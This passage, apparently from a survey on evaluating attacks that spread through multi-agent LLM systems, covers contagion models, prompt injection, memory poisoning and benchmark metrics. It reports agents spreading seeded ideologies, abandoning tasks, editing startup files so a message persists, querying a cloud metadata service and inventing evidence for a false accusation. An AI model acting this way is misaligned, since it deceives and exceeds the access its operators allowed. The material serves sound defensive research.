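$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + (1-s_i(t))\Big[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\big(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

N(i) is the set of agents whose messages agent i reads, β is the chance that one affected neighbour passes the claim on in one round, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it. The average of sᵢ over all agents is the share affected. If this share stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds, Xie and colleagues call this a false consensus.

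An agent is much more likely to adopt the claim when it reads several affected neighbours. With β = 0.37, its chance of adopting the claim in a round is 37% if it reads one affected neighbour and 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, if it reads four. This value of β was fitted for a decentralised topology and was the lowest among the four topologies, but the claim still reached 98% of the agents there.

The fitted values of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so an affected agent had at most a 2.5% chance per round of dropping the claim. These agents rarely recovered on their own. Because δ combines forgetting, self-correction and outside verification, a higher value in another system wouldn't show which of these was responsible.

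The model also gives a quick check for whether a small error will grow. It predicts growth if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues) of the matrix that records which agents read which. In a complete graph of five agents, ρ is 4. In a one-way chain, ρ is 0, so the check predicts no growth, but a claim can still pass from agent to agent to the end of the chain. It's therefore better to run the full equation for chains.

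### Lost constraints and false beliefs: AgentCollabBench

A system can lose true content as well as spread false content. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example of such a loss, in which three agents prepare a configuration file for deploying software. The Configuration Manager passes on a requirement to use one verified container image (a packaged copy of the software). The Security Auditor, working from other information, names a different image. The Deployment Engineer then writes a complete, valid, ready-to-use file that passes every outcome check, even though the verified image is missing from it.

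The benchmark has 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). A language model drafted most of them, and two people reviewed each one independently. The researchers ran four fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-3.5-35B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT 4.1 mini. Each task belongs to at least one of four tests:

| Test | What the researchers plant | What they score | Range of results |
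|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction decay | A firm rule in one agent's instructions, then messages from its peers that invite it to break the rule | Share of the agent's turns that break the rule | 0.9% (Qwen) to 10.1% (Llama) |
| False-belief contagion | A false statement in one agent's context | Share of later responses that endorse the statement or rely on it | 17.7% (GPT) to 40.3% (Llama) |
| Context leakage | Private strings in one task | Share of the strings that appear in the output of a later task | 2.6% (GPT) to 4.9% (Llama) |
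| Tracer durability | A unique identifier that agents should pass on word for word | Deepest layer of the graph it reaches, divided by the graph's depth | 62.6% (Llama) to 94.0% (Qwen) |

The context leakage and tracer durability tests involve no attacker. The planted strings are harmless markers, which the agents leak or lose during ordinary work. The other two tests are closer to communication attacks, because one adds pressure to break a rule and the other adds a false statement. A high score is good for tracer durability and bad for the other three, and Mazumder and colleagues sensibly don't combine the four scores.

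The contagion score is the share of responses affected, not the share of agents. If four agents write five responses each and five of the 20 responses are affected, the score is 25% whether one agent wrote all five or every agent wrote at least one. The score also doesn't distinguish endorsing the statement from relying on it. To get the measures defined above, an evaluator would have to label each agent's responses separately.

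#### What topology explains

Topology explains 7% to 40% of the variation in tracer durability, depending on the model. These percentages are η² values, the share of the variation in scores accounted for by differences between the topologies' averages. For false beliefs, by contrast, topology made a statistically significant difference only with Llama.

With GPT 4.1 mini, the tracer's average score was 96% to 100% in the topologies with direct routes, 78% in a branching tree, and 50% where several branches converge on one agent. The tracer scores well among fully connected agents partly because no intermediate agent has to forward it. Where branches converge, the tracer disappeared 1.6 to 5 times as often per message step as in a chain. In many of these cases, the agent merging the branches received the tracer from one branch but left it out, as the Deployment Engineer did.

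Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular topology, since a code review naturally forms a chain and a consensus task doesn't. They compared topologies on sets of tasks balanced by domain and complexity, but the tasks still differed. The 7–40% figure is therefore an association, and rearranging an existing system might change its results by more or less.

Evaluators should run the tracer test on the clean system before attacking it. If the verified image disappears from half the clean runs, its absence from an attacked run is weak evidence that the attacker removed it. A merging agent that drops minority information might also drop a false claim that came through only one branch, which would make the system look resistant to attack even though the agent drops true minority claims as well.

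### Ideas that spread themselves: Mind Viruses

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that, once adopted, lead an agent to pass them on. In the main setting, six coding agents share files and a task list. To seed an idea, the researchers give one agent a system prompt that contains both a belief and the drive to spread it. This agent can only send messages, so it can't write the idea into the shared files itself. The beliefs include concern for whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over people.

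#### Scoring infection and side effects

Each agent has a memory file. At the end of the run, the researchers warn every agent that it is about to lose its context and give it one more turn to save what matters. A language model then scores the file from 0 to 3. An agent counts as infected only if its file scores 3, which means the agent clearly advocates the idea in its notes. The researchers also tried scoring whole transcripts and asking questions afterwards, but found those methods noisier.

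This measure uses a strict test of belief, but it depends on agents writing things down. DeepSeek V3.2 had a low infection rate for AI welfare because it didn't write to memory, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to limited capability. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that agents resist the attack unless they also save notes in clean runs.

The researchers recorded side effects on behaviour separately. With Gemini 3 Flash and the AI-supremacy idea, some agents abandoned their coding tasks, and some changed startup files so that the message would persist. In one of 20 trials, an agent took the more serious step of sending a request to the cloud server's metadata service. Agents talked about converting or "purging" the others much more often, including in conversations between agents that had both started out clean. The whale idea had milder effects. In one run, agents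 based on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale sounds.

DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model adopted the AI-supremacy idea, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not.

#### Counting steps

When the seeded agent can message everyone, it may infect all five other agents directly. The share affected would then be 100%, even though the idea had travelled only one step. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the seeded agent can message only one other agent, which can message the rest. Infection was much lower in that version, because the idea usually failed to get past the second step.

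To measure how an idea spreads along a longer chain of agents, the researchers had agents meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose their context, keeping only their files. At each step, they ran a fixed number of meetings between infected and new agents and recorded the share of new agents that became infected. If this share is p, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p new agents. When p is 16%, each infected agent would have to meet at least seven.

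These rates apply to a single step, because each step starts only from agents that picked up the idea in the step before. Even at a constant 80%, the chance that the idea is passed on at all ten steps along one particular line of agents is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The idea can also change as it passes from agent to agent. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a message about the Linux infrastructure that the agents ran on. Infection stayed just as frequent while the original ideology faded, so studies need separate scores for whether anything spread and whether the attacker's message spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues measure the second by asking agents questions that would reveal the original ideology.

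Adding a brief warning about such ideas to the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Agents with no task or identity of their own were easier to infect. An evaluator should therefore give agents the same instructions and workload they would have in deployment, and test them with and without the warning.

### Rounds, minutes and denominators

The trace in Huang and colleagues' robot study is a good model for measuring time. It lists events in order and, where applicable, records the sender, the receiver, the round, how far the claim has travelled and the unsafe action involved. Suppose a false claim enters in round 1, a second robot repeats it in round 2, and a third repeats it in round 3. The claim has then reached every robot, but the first violation comes in round 5, when the third robot crosses a forbidden boundary. A defence that checks actions can intervene as late as round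 5, but a defence against the spread has to work by round 2.

The average time to first violation can mislead, because many runs have no violation and are left out of the average. Suppose four of ten runs have a violation, in rounds 2, 2, 3 and 5, for an average of 3. If a defence prevents all but one of the violations in round 2, the average falls to 2, as if the attack had become faster. It's clearer to report the share of runs that have had a violation by the end of each round.

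The number of messages per round also differs between architectures. A round in which every robot speaks may contain far more messages than one in which a planner addresses each robot once, so studies should report the number of messages as well as the number of rounds.

Some systems don't run in rounds. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where over 100 agents, with weeks of conversation history, acted for different people and woke up every few minutes. In one test, an agent received a single message with a request to disclose private data and pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls. It stopped only when the agents hit limits on their actions, so the duration mostly reflects those limits rather than how long the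 agents would have continued without them.

A later Microsoft post gives the spread as "100+ agents", but the original post reports six infected agents on a platform with over 100. Those six are under 6% of the platform, but they would be 100% of the agents exposed if no others could have received the message. The share of agents affected therefore means little without knowing which agents the message could have reached.

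In another test, an attacker got one agent to post a false accusation on the forum. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, but one agent wrote 108 of them. The number of comments measures repetition and attention better than belief, since at least one commenter called the thread a "witch hunt". Other agents invented supporting evidence, which is a stronger sign that the accusation had changed their behaviour. Microsoft Research also saw a small number of agents adopt security-related behaviour that limited how far attacks spread. An evaluator can't easily restore a live platform to its earlier state and rerun it without the attack, so these case studies show that such effects are possible but don't measure how often they occur.

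### After the source is gone

Stopping an attacker doesn't remove all the effects of the attack, because a false claim can persist among the agents in several ways. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three: agents use each other's outputs as premises, encounter the claim repeatedly, and store it unverified for later use.

To find out what keeps the effect going, the evaluator can save the state of an attacked run and continue it in three ways: the attacker carries on, the attacker stops but the altered messages stay in the agents' contexts, or the attacker stops and the evaluator also deletes those messages. If the effect survives deletion, the agents are probably relying on text they wrote themselves. All three continuations need a clean run of the same length for comparison.

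#### Behavioural reach

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures persistence over many sessions. The benchmark tests single agents, but its measures also suit groups. An attacker adds an instruction to one tool result in one session. The agent then works through later tasks, starting each with a fresh context plus whatever it retrieves from memory.

Let z equal 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's objective in a given later session and 0 if it doesn't. *Behavioural reach* (BR) is the share of runs in which this happens at least once, and *task-level behavioural reach* (BRT) is the share of all later tasks on which it happens:

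$$\text{BR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}\geq 1\Big], \qquad \text{BRT} = \frac{\sum_j\sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j-t_{0,j})}$$

Here n is the number of runs, T is the number of sessions in a run, and t₀ is the session with the poisoned result. Both scores exclude session t₀, so an immediate response to the attack can't raise them.

Suppose there are ten runs with ten later tasks each. If the attack affects one task in every run, BR is 100% and BRT is 10%. If it affects every task in a single run, both are 10%. Two of the memory systems tested with GPT-5.6-Luna show a similar difference. With A-MEM, the attack affected 45.7% of runs and 21.0% of later tasks. With Letta, it affected only 16.7% of runs but 15.3% of later tasks, so it seems to have affected most of the later tasks in those runs.

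An agent can retrieve a poisoned note without acting on it. A-MEM returned poisoned content on 89.8% of later tasks, but the agent carried out the attacker's objective on only 23.4% of those. Deleting the original note might not remove all the poisoned content, because in about 40% of the cases where A-MEM returned such content, at least some of it came from entries written or rewritten in later sessions.

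Reach usually declined with time. In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed different kinds of work, it was lower after 30 sessions than in the first ten for four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15% of tasks. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless sessions, reach in Letta fell to zero. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore exaggerate how long an attack lasts in a system that has been in use for a while.

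To apply these measures to several agents, the evaluator would remove the compromised agent from the later tasks and count those on which an *honest* agent carries out the objective.

#### A poisoned record of success

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, run almost exactly this test. Three agents debate multiple-choice questions over two rounds and share a memory of past successes. One of the agents is malicious and helps the team answer an earlier question correctly, but also adds false guidance about a later one to the discussion. The system stores the whole discussion as a success and may retrieve it when the later question comes up.

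The researchers also ran a version in which an honest agent replaced the malicious one before the later question, and another in which the memory was clean and the malicious agent gave the same guidance directly. The table shows how often the team switched from a correct answer to the attacker's chosen answer. All agents ran on GPT-5.4-nano. The basic memory stores full discussions, while G-Memory organises them before reuse.

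| Memory | Questions | Direct claim, clean memory | Poisoned memory, attacker absent | Poisoned memory, attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Basic | TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Basic | MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory | MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| G-Memory | TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
| G-Memory | MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

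The column with the attacker absent is the best evidence of persistence. The team's answer needs two of the three votes, so if the team is wrong when the attacker is absent, at least two honest agents must have chosen the wrong answer. When the attacker is present, it can cast one of those votes.

Ahn and Chang conclude that false guidance gains influence when it comes from a record of success. The results support this well for the basic memory. But with G-Memory, the direct claim was more effective on TruthfulQA than the poisoned record alone. The TruthfulQA rates may also include ordinary randomness, because each question has only two options and any new error counts as a success for the attacker. Each condition ran only once, and a second clean run would show how much randomness affects the rates.

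Dividing the attack into three stages helps locate the weak point. On MMLU-Pro with the basic memory, the system stored the false guidance in 98.8% of cases, retrieved it in 86.6% of those, and gave the attacker's answer in 38.0% of the cases where it retrieved the guidance, which multiplies to 32.5% overall. With G-Memory, the retrieval rate was only 51% to 58%, so better retrieval rules can reduce the effect of a poisoned record even if it stays in memory.

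With another model, Gemma4-31B, the researchers could measure the honest agents' confidence. Poisoned memory alone raised their average confidence in the wrong answer to 0.61 before they had read any messages. A round of debate without the attacker lowered it only to 0.59, probably because all three agents had read the same record.

These results depend on some conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker knows the later question in advance, and the basic memory uses the answer key to identify successful discussions. A system in ordinary use has no answer key and might store a different mix of records.

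### Whether a defence restores behaviour

A defence can bring accuracy back to normal but leave the agents working together worse than before. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) treat this as a trade-off between security and collaboration. Measuring the trade-off requires clean and attacked runs, each with and without the defence. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite the same study for showing that malicious instructions can spread between collaborating agents with few tools.

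Suppose a company tells the checker to distrust messages from other agents. These hypothetical results are for 100 orders in each condition, and the last row covers 100 genuine corrections from the planner, such as a new delivery address:

| | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Clean, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct orders | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Orders with all checks done | 90 | 35 | 88 | 91 |
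| Genuine corrections accepted | 85 | 84 | 31 | 30 |

The number of correct orders hardly changes, so it reveals neither the attack nor the cost of the defence. For the checks, the share of the loss that the defence restores is

$$\frac{88-35}{90-35} \approx 96\%$$

The defence works very well by this measure, but the checker now rejects most genuine corrections, even when nobody is attacking (last column). Reporting only the first two rows would hide this side effect.

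The same applies to published defences. Huang and colleagues' gate, which verifies claims before robots reuse them, cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. To tell whether the gate restored normal behaviour, an evaluator would also need to know whether the robots still shared true observations and finished their tasks about as quickly as before. Xie and colleagues report that their defence, which tracks where claims come from, prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. But an agent that is free of the false claim at the end of a run may have acted on it earlier, for example by sending a payment that its later correction doesn't reverse.

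A test of warnings needs a control to check that the agent still accepts honest requests. An agent warned about contagious ideas should ignore another agent that tells it to abandon its work to help save whales, but it should still change tasks when the planner has a good reason to ask. The evaluator can write pairs of malicious and honest requests with similar wording and record how often the warned agent accepts each. If it rejects both equally often, the warning has made it less cooperative without helping it tell them apart.

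A team can also detect an attack without recovering from it. Ahn and Chang added an auditing agent that reviews discussions afterwards, and counted an attack as successful only if the auditor flagged none of the questions involved. Under this rule, the success rate on MedMCQA with the basic memory fell from 79.1% to 67.2%. But the auditor doesn't remove records from memory or change answers, so the teams still gave the wrong answers in the cases it caught. Testing recovery would mean deleting the flagged records, giving the team new questions on the same subject, and checking whether its answers and discussions match those of a team that never had the poisoned record.

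A useful final check is to switch the defence off and run a few more tasks. If the old behaviour returns, the defence was only suppressing it, and the false content is still somewhere in the agents' notes.

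## Measuring shifts in tool use, reasoning and communication style

An attack can change how honest agents work without causing any clearly wrong action. The checker in the purchase example might open fewer supplier records, do its checks in a different order or stop asking the planner questions, and each of these would sometimes be fine. To detect such a change, the evaluator has to compare behaviour across many clean and attacked runs.

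### How often agents use each tool

Suppose the checker has three tools. It can search for suppliers, verify an order against a supplier's record, or submit the order to the buyer. These are the (hypothetical) shares of its tool calls:

| | Search | Verify | Submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Attacked runs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A common measure of the difference between two sets of shares is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to choose between the clean and attacked runs, then shows you one tool call drawn at random from the chosen group. As *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains, the divergence is the amount by which that one call reduces your uncertainty about which group it came from. It ranges from 0 bits, when the shares are identical, to 1 bit, when the two groups have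 no tools in common. The formula is

$$D_{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here p and q are the clean and attacked shares, and m is their midpoint, which is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the example. Searching contributes nothing because its share stays the same. The clean sum is 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.058, and the attacked sum is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.066. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.062 bits.

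Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here it is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, which means that 20 percentage points of the checker's activity have moved from verifying to submitting.

Some papers report the square root of the divergence, which has the similar name Jensen–Shannon distance. *COGENT* (2026), which compares simulated computer users with real people, does this. The distance in the example is 0.25, so it's important to state which measure a figure refers to.

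### How large a divergence arises by chance

Two samples of tool calls will differ a little even if nothing has changed. Since the divergence can't be negative, these chance differences don't average out to zero. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, work out how large they should be. Their subject is credit-risk models, but the mathematics also applies to tool calls. Converted to bits, the result is

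$$D_{JS} \approx \frac{1}{8\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of calls in the two samples, B is the number of tools, and χ² is a chi-squared random variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. For three tools, this gives:

| Tool calls in each sample | Average divergence when nothing changed | Level that 5% of comparisons exceed |
|---|---|---|
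| 25 | 0.029 bits | 0.086 bits |
| 100 | 0.007 bits | 0.022 bits |
| 400 | 0.002 bits | 0.005 bits |

A divergence of 0.062 bits is therefore unremarkable with 25 calls in each sample, but strong evidence of a change with 100.

The formula assumes every call is an independent draw. But an agent that has just searched may be more likely to search again, so real clean runs probably differ more than the table indicates. The evaluator should therefore compare clean runs with each other, as with the other measures. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend permutation tests for small samples. With agents, this means shuffling the "clean" and "attacked" labels among whole runs many times and checking how often the divergence is at least as large as the one observed.

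### Why the named shift tells more

The divergence doesn't show what changed. Suppose the attack instead made the checker suspicious, so that 26 percentage points of its activity moved from searching to verifying. The divergence would again be about 0.062 bits, although the checker would be more careful.

The divergence also doesn't reflect how serious a change is. If one call in fifty went to a tool that changes a supplier's bank details instead of to a search, the divergence would be only 0.010 bits. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, also point out that the divergence doesn't determine whether a change is desirable. When the cost of each outcome is known, they suggest multiplying it by the outcome's probability and adding up the results.

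*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) measured both a distance and a named shift on the same data. The study asked six current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose one of four words to complete a sentence. Each model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times with each size of an invented group whose members had all chosen the same word. The named shift is the increase in how often the model chose the group's word.

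When that word was one the model often produced unprompted, the shift grew from 22 percentage points with one invented participant to 49 with ten. When the word was far in meaning from the model's favourite, the shift was close to zero. In 1,564 of 1,584 comparisons, the total variation distance was within 0.02 of the size of the named shift, so the distance added almost no information. This was partly because two of the four words in the design were fillers that the models almost never chose.

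If the evaluator knows what change the attacker wants, it's best to measure that change directly. A distance is more useful for finding changes nobody predicted. The evaluator can then look up which tools account for them.

Shares also don't show the number of calls. In the example, the checker's share of verifying would fall from 30% to 10% if it verified three times in both runs but made 10 calls in the clean run and 30 in the attacked one. And when researchers pool the calls from all runs before calculating the shares, as *COGENT* does, long runs count for more. Suppose that nine attacked runs each have the normal 3 verifications in 10 calls, but in the tenth the checker gets stuck and makes 110 searches and no verifications. That one run lowers the pooled share of verifying from 30% to 13.5%. Reporting the average number of calls per run for each tool avoids both problems.

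### The order of calls

A checker that submits an order before verifying it uses each tool as often as one that verifies first, so the divergence between their tool-use frequencies is zero. The sequence of steps also matters in an example from *Defining AI Agents* (2026), where an agent confirms receipt of a returned item, restocks it and refunds the customer. If something interrupts the agent partway, the consequences depend on which steps it has already taken.

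Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, captures order. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i calls of the clean run and the first j calls of the attacked run, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\big\{D(i-1,j-1)+s_{ij},\;\; 1+\min[D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1)]\big\}$$

with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. The substitution cost s is 0 if the two calls match and 1 if they don't. Turning "search, verify, submit" into "search, submit, verify" takes two edits. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a normalised distance of 2/3.

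The penalties are adjustable. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, assigns a penalty of 0.5 when the tool is the same but its arguments differ. This rule distinguishes a checker that verifies the order against the wrong supplier's record from one that uses the right record.

Clean runs also differ from one another in these respects. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, six models each ran the same 19 tasks ten times. The normalised edit distance between tool sequences averaged 0.13, ranging from 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.29 for Llama 3.3 70B. The arguments passed to tools varied more than the choice of tools. The study tested single agents on fairly old models, so an evaluator needs a new baseline for each system. Preferably, each kind of task should have its own baseline too, since ambiguous requests led to less consistent behaviour.

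Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, warn that measures based on action types may penalise valid alternatives. For example, an extra search and a missing verification each count as one edit, but only the missing verification weakens the company's safeguard. When two sequences differ in length, *COGENT* ignores the unmatched end of the longer one, so an attacked run that copies a clean run and then adds a fraudulent payment would have a distance of zero. It is therefore worth adding a direct measure, such as the share of orders that the checker verified before submitting them.

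### Comparing what agents write

Exact wording is a poor basis for comparing agents' responses. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, the final responses matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had made the same sequence of tool calls. Embedding-based scores are less affected by rewording, but Shahriyar and colleagues' tests showed that they can also fail to detect a changed payee.

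One alternative is to compare meaning. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses a model to test whether one statement implies or contradicts another. It treats two actions as equivalent if each implies the other, as different if they contradict each other, and as partly overlapping otherwise. Another option is to sort messages into categories and compare the share of messages in each, as with tool calls. Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend grouping answers that mean the same thing before counting them, and point out that the grouping needs validation. For example, a careless grouping could hide the effect of an attack by putting "approved" and "approved subject to finance" together.

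### Twelve measures in one number: the Agent Stability Index

With so many measures, it is tempting to combine them. The Agent Stability Index (ASI), which Rath proposed in January 2026, has twelve dimensions in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of written reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
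| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools agents choose, the order of calls, the parameter values |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree, messages needed per handoff, how well agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length, new kinds of error, how often people intervene |

Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three dimensions in each group and adds up the weighted averages:

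$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar{R} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{C} + 0.20\,\bar{B}$$

Rath calculates it over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The reported results come from 847 simulated workflows, with agents modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems. The task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones, a relative fall of 42%. The methods describe only simulated workflows and timeframes, although the paper's list of limitations mentions data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, which sounds like evidence from real deployments. The 42% therefore depends on the assumptions built into the simulation and doesn't measure how much real agents drift.

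The simulated results are also partly circular. Drifting systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but the intervention rate is one of the twelve dimensions of the score, so needing more help lowers a system's score by definition. The cutoff for drift also varies. It is 0.85 for the finding that drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, but the comparison of success rates counts only systems below 0.70 as drifting.

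A later paper, *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), repeats the 42% figure and correctly describes the workflows as simulated. It also treats both papers' use of a related divergence to track tool use as validation of its own approach, but this similarity does not show that the measure detects drift in real agents.

#### Adapting the index to attacks

The index was built to measure drift over long use, so it compares a system with its own first 20 interactions. Measuring the effect of an attack requires a comparison with matched clean runs instead. In Rath's simulated control group, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions without any attacker. If an attacked system's score fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the same period, the baseline comparison would give an effect of 0.34. A clean run would have dropped by 0.27 anyway, so the attack would account for only 0.07.

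The windows also need to change. A single purchase may take only a dozen interactions, so the run would end before the first window was full. In a longer run, the surrounding ordinary interactions would dilute the measured effect of a brief attack. The evaluator should instead start measuring when an honest agent first reads the altered message, and compare the results with the same stage of the clean runs.

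The score should cover only honest agents, and the cutoff should come from differences between clean runs instead of a fixed 0.75. Human interventions and errors are better reported separately, because they often result from a change in behaviour.

### Keeping actions, reasoning and messages apart: M3-Bench

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores each agent's actions, stated reasoning and messages separately. Eleven models and 50 people played its 24 games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma, Werewolf and a simplified form of poker. Fixed rules score the actions, while Claude Opus 4.5 scores the stated reasoning. A language model also gives each message one of 15 labels, such as promise, threat, accusation or withholding information. An evaluator could use these labels to check whether an attack changes communication style, for instance by increasing the share of accusations.

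One game shows what the separate scores add. Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both knew when the game would end. These are Kimi's scores, out of 100:

| Rounds | Cooperative actions | Prosocial motives in its reasoning | Self-interest in its reasoning | Cooperative tone | Strength of its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
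| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

Kimi defected only in the last round, but its stated reasoning had already become more self-interested and its promises weaker. A test that measured only actions would have shown almost no change until round 10. But one game isn't enough to tell how often such a shift comes before a defection, and Kimi had a reason to defect even without an attack, because it knew when the game would end.

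M3-Bench has no message attacker. An evaluator could add one by playing each game with and without altered messages and comparing each of the three scores separately. The benchmark summarises how well the scores agree using their standard deviation, σ, but σ alone would not be enough because it would stay the same if an attack lowered all three scores by 30 points.

### How combined scores mislead

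The weights in a combined score can determine whether an attack shows up. Each tool-use dimension has a weight of a third of 0.25 in the ASI. If the checker's choice of tools changed completely but everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.917. Even if all three tool-use dimensions fell to zero, it would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the cutoff. Rath gives no reason for these weights.

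Xie, Shi and colleagues tested their weighting by ranking the models again under four others. The new rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 with the original, where 1 means the same order, and the top three models stayed the same. This is a sensible check, but an evaluator of attacks would have to repeat it for the difference between clean and attacked runs, because that difference can change with the weighting even when the ranking of models is stable.

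Opposite changes can also cancel out. Agents that all believe the same false claim may agree more often and need fewer messages to hand over work, which raises the coordination score. If agreement rises by 0.2 and stability in the choice of tools falls by 0.2, the ASI doesn't change. Averages across tasks have the same problem. In M3-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's messages scored 10 points higher than its actions in Werewolf but 7 points lower in poker, so the average gap over the two games is only 1.5 points.

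In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deal with part of this problem by leaving safety out of their overall score. They argue that an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They also advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter most for their application. They measure 15 models on twelve metrics without adversarial attacks, but their advice also applies to attacks because very different behaviour can lead to similar totals, as with TAMAS's combined score.

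Harmless rewording can also lower a combined score. The ASI includes the edit distance between agents' written reasoning, which is likely to be large even when two runs follow the same argument in different words. The harmless-paraphrase control can test for this. If the ASI falls as much after a paraphrase as after an attack, it is mostly measuring wording.

A measure without this sensitivity can miss changes in behaviour that matter. Bouchard and Chauhan have a language model judge whether two runs reach the same task-relevant outcome. This was one of the better ways to predict whether an agent would succeed. But in the purchase example, both runs end with the right monitors on order, so the judge could well rate them as equivalent even though the checker skipped its checks in one of them.

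Finally, an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. Xie, Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their reasoning score as a measure only of what the agent states. Stated reasoning can still expose contradictions, for example if the checker writes that it compared the prices but the log contains no call to the verify tool. A change in the explanation alone is weaker evidence, because the checker may mention the finance department's approval but have skipped the check for another reason. Replaying the step without the false claim is a better test.

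## Computing and reporting the result

The attack success rate is the figure most readers will remember from an evaluation, and it's easy to misread. Of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 13 compute one, but they count different events as successes, over different kinds of cases. A 60% rate in one benchmark may not mean the same thing as a 60% rate in another, so it makes no sense to rank systems by rates from different benchmarks.

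### Why the rates don't compare

Studies differ widely in what they count as a successful attack, and a system could resist the attack in one study but not in another. Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, count an attack as successful only if it compromises at least one agent beyond the one where it started. For Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, an attack succeeds when an agent that answered a question correctly on its own gives the attacker's answer after receiving a forged record. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of multi-agent web systems, successful attacks on GPT models appear as crashes.

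The same runs can give very different attack success rates depending on whether success is counted per run or per task. Shahriyar and colleagues tested each task with several hostile notes. By one of their counts, the attack on the Mistral model worked in 82 of 450 hostile runs (18%) but on 45 of 64 tasks (70%), because a task counted as a success if any of its notes worked.

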